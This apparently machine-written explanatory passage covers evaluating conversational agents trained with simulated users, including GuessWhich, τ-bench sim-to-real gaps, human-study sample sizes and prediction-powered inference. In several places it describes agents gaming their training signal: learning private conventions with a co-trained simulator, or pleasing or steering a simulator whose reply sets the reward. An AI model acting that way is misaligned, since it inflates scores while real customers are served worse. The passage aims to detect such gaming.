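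The tests themselves also need to be checked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also includes cases with a known effect. It sets the acceptable range of results in advance and treats paraphrases of the same question as a group, because they aren't independent evidence.

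The airline could test its checks by first running them on two identical copies of the original pair, which should pass. It could then instruct a simulated customer to say "window seat" when she means a deadline, and teach the agent to understand her. That pair should fail at least one check. A third trial would use a customer who recites her whole instruction. These trials are worth running because the simulator-quality measures that Zhou and colleagues examined missed favouritism even when the researchers had deliberately introduced it.

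When a check stops a run, the developer should return to the last checkpoint that passed and use the cross-play table to decide what to change. If the excess has grown, training with more varied partners may help. If the simulated customer has become easier for every agent, new partners with the same reward are likely to change in the same way, so the developer has to freeze the customer or change its reward.

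## When is a test with real people needed, and how large must it be?

Changing partners or paraphrasing messages can show that an agent depends on its simulated user, but neither test measures how well the agent serves people. A 2017 experiment shows how much the results of such tests can differ from results with real people.

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two bots to play an image-guessing game. The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, asks ten questions and then tries to find the photograph in a large collection. Both bots first learned to imitate human conversations about photographs. They then trained together and shared a reward for each round that brought the questioner's estimate closer to the photograph. The answerer corresponds to the agent and the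 questioner to the simulated user.

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used people as the questioners. In its version of the game, GuessWhich, a person asks nine questions and then clicks on pictures until they find the right one. The study included 560 games, half with the original answerer and half with the jointly trained one. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

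| Who asks the questions | Original answerer | Jointly trained answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Original questioner | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Jointly trained questioner | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| People | 6.86 | 7.19 |

Joint training reduced the number of guesses the pair of bots took from 5.6 to 4.7. People did slightly worse with the trained answerer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). They rated the two answerers about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

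The first two rows explain most of this. Replacing only the questioner brings the whole gain of 0.9 guesses, while replacing only the answerer brings 0.3. The trained questioner does equally well with either answerer. Training had mainly improved the bot on the user's side, which a person replaces in real use. Takanobu and colleagues' dialogue system had the same problem, as its simulated user improved far more than its agent.

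The study does not prove that the trained answerer was useless to people. The published margins of error give a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.4 guesses better to 1.1 guesses worse. This rules out a gain as large as the bots' 0.9 guesses, but not one of 0.3, which is what the answerer contributed with the original questioner.

### Reading a dialogue is not taking part in it

Das and colleagues had also tested their bots with people, who did better with dialogues from the trained bots. People read a dialogue between two bots and tried to pick the photograph it was about from 16 candidates. On average, the right photograph was their 3.70th choice with the original bots and their 2.73rd with the trained ones. The researchers concluded that the bots "do not deviate off English".

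The two findings are compatible. The readers saw questions from the trained questioner, which had learned to ask what the answerer could answer well. In GuessWhich, people asked their own questions, which were not tailored to the answerer in this way. A reading test can therefore detect a private code without showing whether the agent can handle what people choose to say.

*Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization* (Zhou, Arnold and Yu, 2019) tested three questioners with people answering. Each had five questions to find a picture among 20. One used Das and colleagues' method, in which the reward changes the choice of every word. With a bot answering, this questioner and the researchers' own ranked the right picture almost equally well. When people answered and the captions came from the dataset, the first won 59.6% of games and the second won 67.5%. When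 people also wrote the captions, the first won 29.2% and the second won 67.6%.

Only six students took part, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall of 30 points is hard to dismiss. After word-level reward training, the model also gave questions that people really ask about one-seventh of the per-word probability it had given them before. The students still rated the model's questions 4.19 out of 5 for fluency, so they probably would not have noticed the change by reading them.

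### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Current language models write far better than these bots, but they still don't behave like typical customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, using the same agent. The paper scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in behaviour, in the agent's success rate and in ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

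Real customers wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, it wrote short messages in 1% of turns and was polite in 49%. Simulators generally gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

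The simulators also rated the agent's work too favourably, with GPT-5.1 overestimating its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. τ-bench's own reward also matched people's opinions poorly. People considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and not done or only partly done in 33% of those that earned full reward. Some of them may have been wrong about the booking, since a customer can't see the database. An airline therefore has to decide before a human test whether to measure correct bookings, customer satisfaction or both.

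Seshadri and colleagues had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each try four retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but within the United States they were 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. A test with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed these gaps. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so they cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

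Simulated results were also a poor predictor of which tasks were hard for people. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they blamed the user alone, often because the user had misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping customers make themselves clear.

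Some findings from simulated users carry over to real people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) simulated people who consult an assistant while playing the board game Othello. Simulated players who asked for a solution usually got a correct one, as real players did, but a pattern found among real players who think aloud did not appear in the simulation. Without the human data, nobody could have known which simulated result matched real players.

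### A rule for when to involve people

Simulation is enough to find bugs and reject clearly bad versions of an agent. If an agent invents a flight or books without permission, the developer can see the fault in the transcript and fix it, even if the simulated customer was unrealistic. A large drop in success across several simulators is also a good reason to reject a version.

A small drop in an agent's score with simulated users is weak evidence that the agent has become worse. In the earlier example of simulator collapse, a developer who always kept the higher-scoring agent would have discarded the better one. A failure on a single task is also weak evidence, because the simulator may have caused it.

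A test with people becomes necessary in four situations.

The first case that calls for a test with real people is when training has updated both the agent and the simulated user. Part of the gain may then come from changes in the simulated user, and testing with an outside simulator may not expose this because that simulator may share the same unusual habits.

The second case is when the reward depends on what the user says, such as a rating or acceptance of an offer. The agent can then learn to please or steer the simulator.

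The third case is when held-out simulators disagree about which agent is better. Running more simulated conversations will only make each simulator's estimate more precise. Published scores for simulator quality don't settle the matter either. In their 2026 tests, Zhou and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, and four existing sets of quality measures detected six, five, six and none of them. Their own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with such faults in mind. When they used it to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately wasn't the one that behaved most like the real users.

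The fourth case is when the developer wants to make a claim about people, such as "customers get the right flight more often". A test with real people is then needed even if the simulator was frozen and all held-out simulators agree. Suh and colleagues' assistant gained 20 points with its frozen role-playing user, but people could hardly tell it from the original assistant.

Under this rule, the human test may still have a good result. Most of the gains made by Liao and colleagues' negotiators carried over to people, though only the games with people showed when further training had begun to do harm.

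### Are human studies too slow and noisy?

The obvious objection to the rule is that a developer can run 10,000 simulated conversations overnight, while a human study takes weeks and may still end without a clear answer. In Carroll and colleagues' study of Overcooked players, for example, the result was significant only after the researchers excluded some games.

Running more simulated conversations reduces noise but not the simulator's bias. On τ-bench, the most optimistic simulators overestimated the agent's success rate by 14 points. A test with 200 real people has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. A test with 12 has a standard error of about 14 points, so it would have estimated the success rate about as well as those simulators did.

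This argument is weaker for comparing two agents, because some of a simulator's bias affects both and cancels. The difference between agents is also usually small, so a human test needs many more people to detect it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and each person has one conversation, the number of people needed for each agent is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

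The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Improvement to detect | People per agent |
|---|---|
| 80% → 82% | about 6,000 |
| 80% → 85% | about 900 |
| 80% → 90% | about 200 |
| 80% → 95% | about 70 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. To detect a rise from 80% to 85%, the airline needs 1,800 conversations in total. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that pace the conversations would take 260 to 300 hours. Paying participants $15 an hour would cost $4,000 to $4,500, without recruitment fees. That is reasonable before a release but too much to spend after every change to the training.

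Many published studies are smaller than this. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained one customer-service agent partly on conversations with more varied simulated users, and another only on conversations with the standard simulator. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. The paper describes this 6.9-point difference as a 23% improvement. If each agent had half the chats, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +19 points. Detecting a true difference of this size would take about 725 chats per agent. The new training method may well be better, but the difference in success rates is weak evidence that it is.

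The opposite mistake is to treat a result like p = 0.44 as proof that two agents are equally good. The airline would need about 790 people per agent to show that a new agent is at most 5 percentage points worse than the old one, assuming both have true success rates of 80% and the test is one-sided at the 5% level with 80% power.

### Smaller tests that are still worth running

A developer who only wants to discover problems needs far fewer people. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations, 59 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a private convention confuses half of all customers, five conversations give a 97% chance. A pilot with 60 people can catch a serious misunderstanding before the airline pays for a larger study, though it can't measure a five-point improvement. Someone has to read the conversations, because a private convention may not appear as an error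 in the logs.

Having each person try both agents can also reduce the number of people needed. That number then depends on how often the two agents get different results with the same person. Suppose only the new agent succeeds with 10% of people, and only the old one succeeds with 5%. Detecting the five-point difference takes about 460 people with two conversations each, instead of 1,800 people with one each. Each person's two tasks have to be different but equally hard, and half the participants should start with each agent.

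More conversations per person also save on recruitment, but they count for less than conversations with new people. As with the simulators whose errors were correlated, the loss depends on the correlation r between one person's results. With m conversations per person, the study needs this many times as many conversations:

1 + (m − 1) · r

If each person has four conversations, and the correlation between one person's conversations is 0.1, the required number of conversations rises by a factor of 1.3, from 900 per agent to about 1,170. That takes about 290 people. GuessWhich had 560 games from only 56 players, ten each. At the same correlation, those games would give about as much information as 295 independent ones.

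All these numbers are for a single group of customers. To learn whether a five-point gain holds for speakers of each of two dialects, the airline needs about 900 people per agent from each group.

### Combining a few people with many simulations

A developer can also use simulated conversations to make a human study more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for this, which combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. The method's confidence intervals remain valid no matter how poor the predictions are.

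For the airline, the steps would be:

1. Collect a large pool of realistic tasks and draw some of them at random for the human study.
2. Have people attempt those tasks with the agent, and have the simulator attempt the same ones.
3. Run the simulator on the remaining tasks as well.
4. Adjust the human result for any difference between the two sets of simulated results.

Written as a formula, the estimate is

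H + λ · (S_rest − S_shared)

H is the success rate with people, S_shared is the simulator's success rate on the same tasks, and S_rest is its rate on the remaining tasks. λ sets how much weight the simulator's results get. Suppose people succeed on 66% of their tasks, and the simulator succeeds on 84% of the same tasks and 82% of the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 66 + (82 − 84) = 64%. It is two points lower because the simulator's results suggest that people got slightly easier tasks. The simulator's 18-point overestimate cancels because it is in both of its scores.

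*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. When the simulator predicts human results badly, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the ordinary average of the human results.

How much the method can shrink the human sample depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and human results on the same task. With the best λ and unlimited simulated tasks, the sample can shrink to 1 − ρ² of its original size.

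| Correlation ρ | Share of the human sample still needed | People, instead of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 864 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 675 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 459 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 171 |

High correlations are hard to reach when each person has one conversation that either succeeds or fails. Suppose the agent's success rate with people averages 45% and varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if a simulator predicted every task's success rate perfectly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.2 with individual results, because most of the variation comes from the particular person and from chance. The airline would need only 4% fewer participants. For a larger reduction, the tasks would have to differ much more in difficulty, or the simulator would have to predict how a particular customer behaves.

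Published results are similarly modest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested models that imitate particular people. At best, their predictions could reduce the human sample to about 93.3% of its original size (a correlation of about 0.26). They could not make up for a 10% shortfall in participants. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and a standard version of the method helped only marginally. A version that learned where the model tends to agree with people did better. A developer can use a pilot study to estimate how much smaller the human sample can be, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the sample size.

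A jointly trained simulator would be especially poor at predicting which tasks will be difficult for people. If the simulator and agent succeed together on 99% of tasks, their results hardly vary from task to task, so they provide almost no information for that prediction.

### Participants who learn

People also adapt to an agent, as the Overcooked players did. GuessWhich players could learn which kinds of question the answerer handled well and ask more of those. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each person to ten games so that a few experienced players could not dominate the results.

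How often testers have used the agent matters particularly after joint training, because people may be able to learn a private convention. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60% of people in their first conversation and 90% in their tenth. Its average over ten conversations could look respectable, but few airline customers call often enough to get far past their first. The tenth conversation is more relevant for an office assistant that the same person uses every day. An airline should report success separately for each session and use the result that matches how much experience its customers will have with the agent.

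Learning also complicates tests in which each person tries both agents, because a habit picked up from one may help or hurt with the other. If the first agent changes how people talk to the second, the developer should compare only each person's first conversation or give each person a single agent.

Discarding the conversations of participants who leave early makes an agent look better than it is if they left because it frustrated them. In GuessWhich, about 23% of the people who started a set of ten games did not finish, and the researchers discarded their games. For a booking agent, it is safer to count an abandoned conversation as a failure.

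The instructions given to participants can also spoil a human test. A participant who receives the whole scenario at the start can copy it into the first message, and so behave like the simulated customer who reveals everything at once. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* avoided this by showing participants the details one at a time during the conversation.

### Human data can serve as a fresh test only once

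Developers can use the conversations from a human test to improve the agent or the simulator, but a later score on the same conversations will no longer be independent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* keeps its human conversations out of training for this reason and recommends separate sets for improving a simulator and for testing it.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* then used 495 conversations from that study as the target for its simulated users. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the program that generates the users' personalities, keeping versions whose users behaved more like the recorded people. High similarity to those recordings is therefore partly a result of this selection, even if some tasks were held back. The paper's stronger evidence comes from new judgments by people who did not know which users were real. They thought the new simulated users were human 80.4% of the time, compared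 with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

A test can lose its independence even if the agent is never trained on the data, because the results may be used to choose which version to launch. Suppose the airline tests ten versions of its agent with 200 people each, and all ten really succeed 80% of the time. By chance alone, the highest score will average about 84%. If the airline launches that version and advertises the 84%, the agent will still succeed with only 80% of customers. Before advertising a success rate, the airline has to test the chosen version again with new people.
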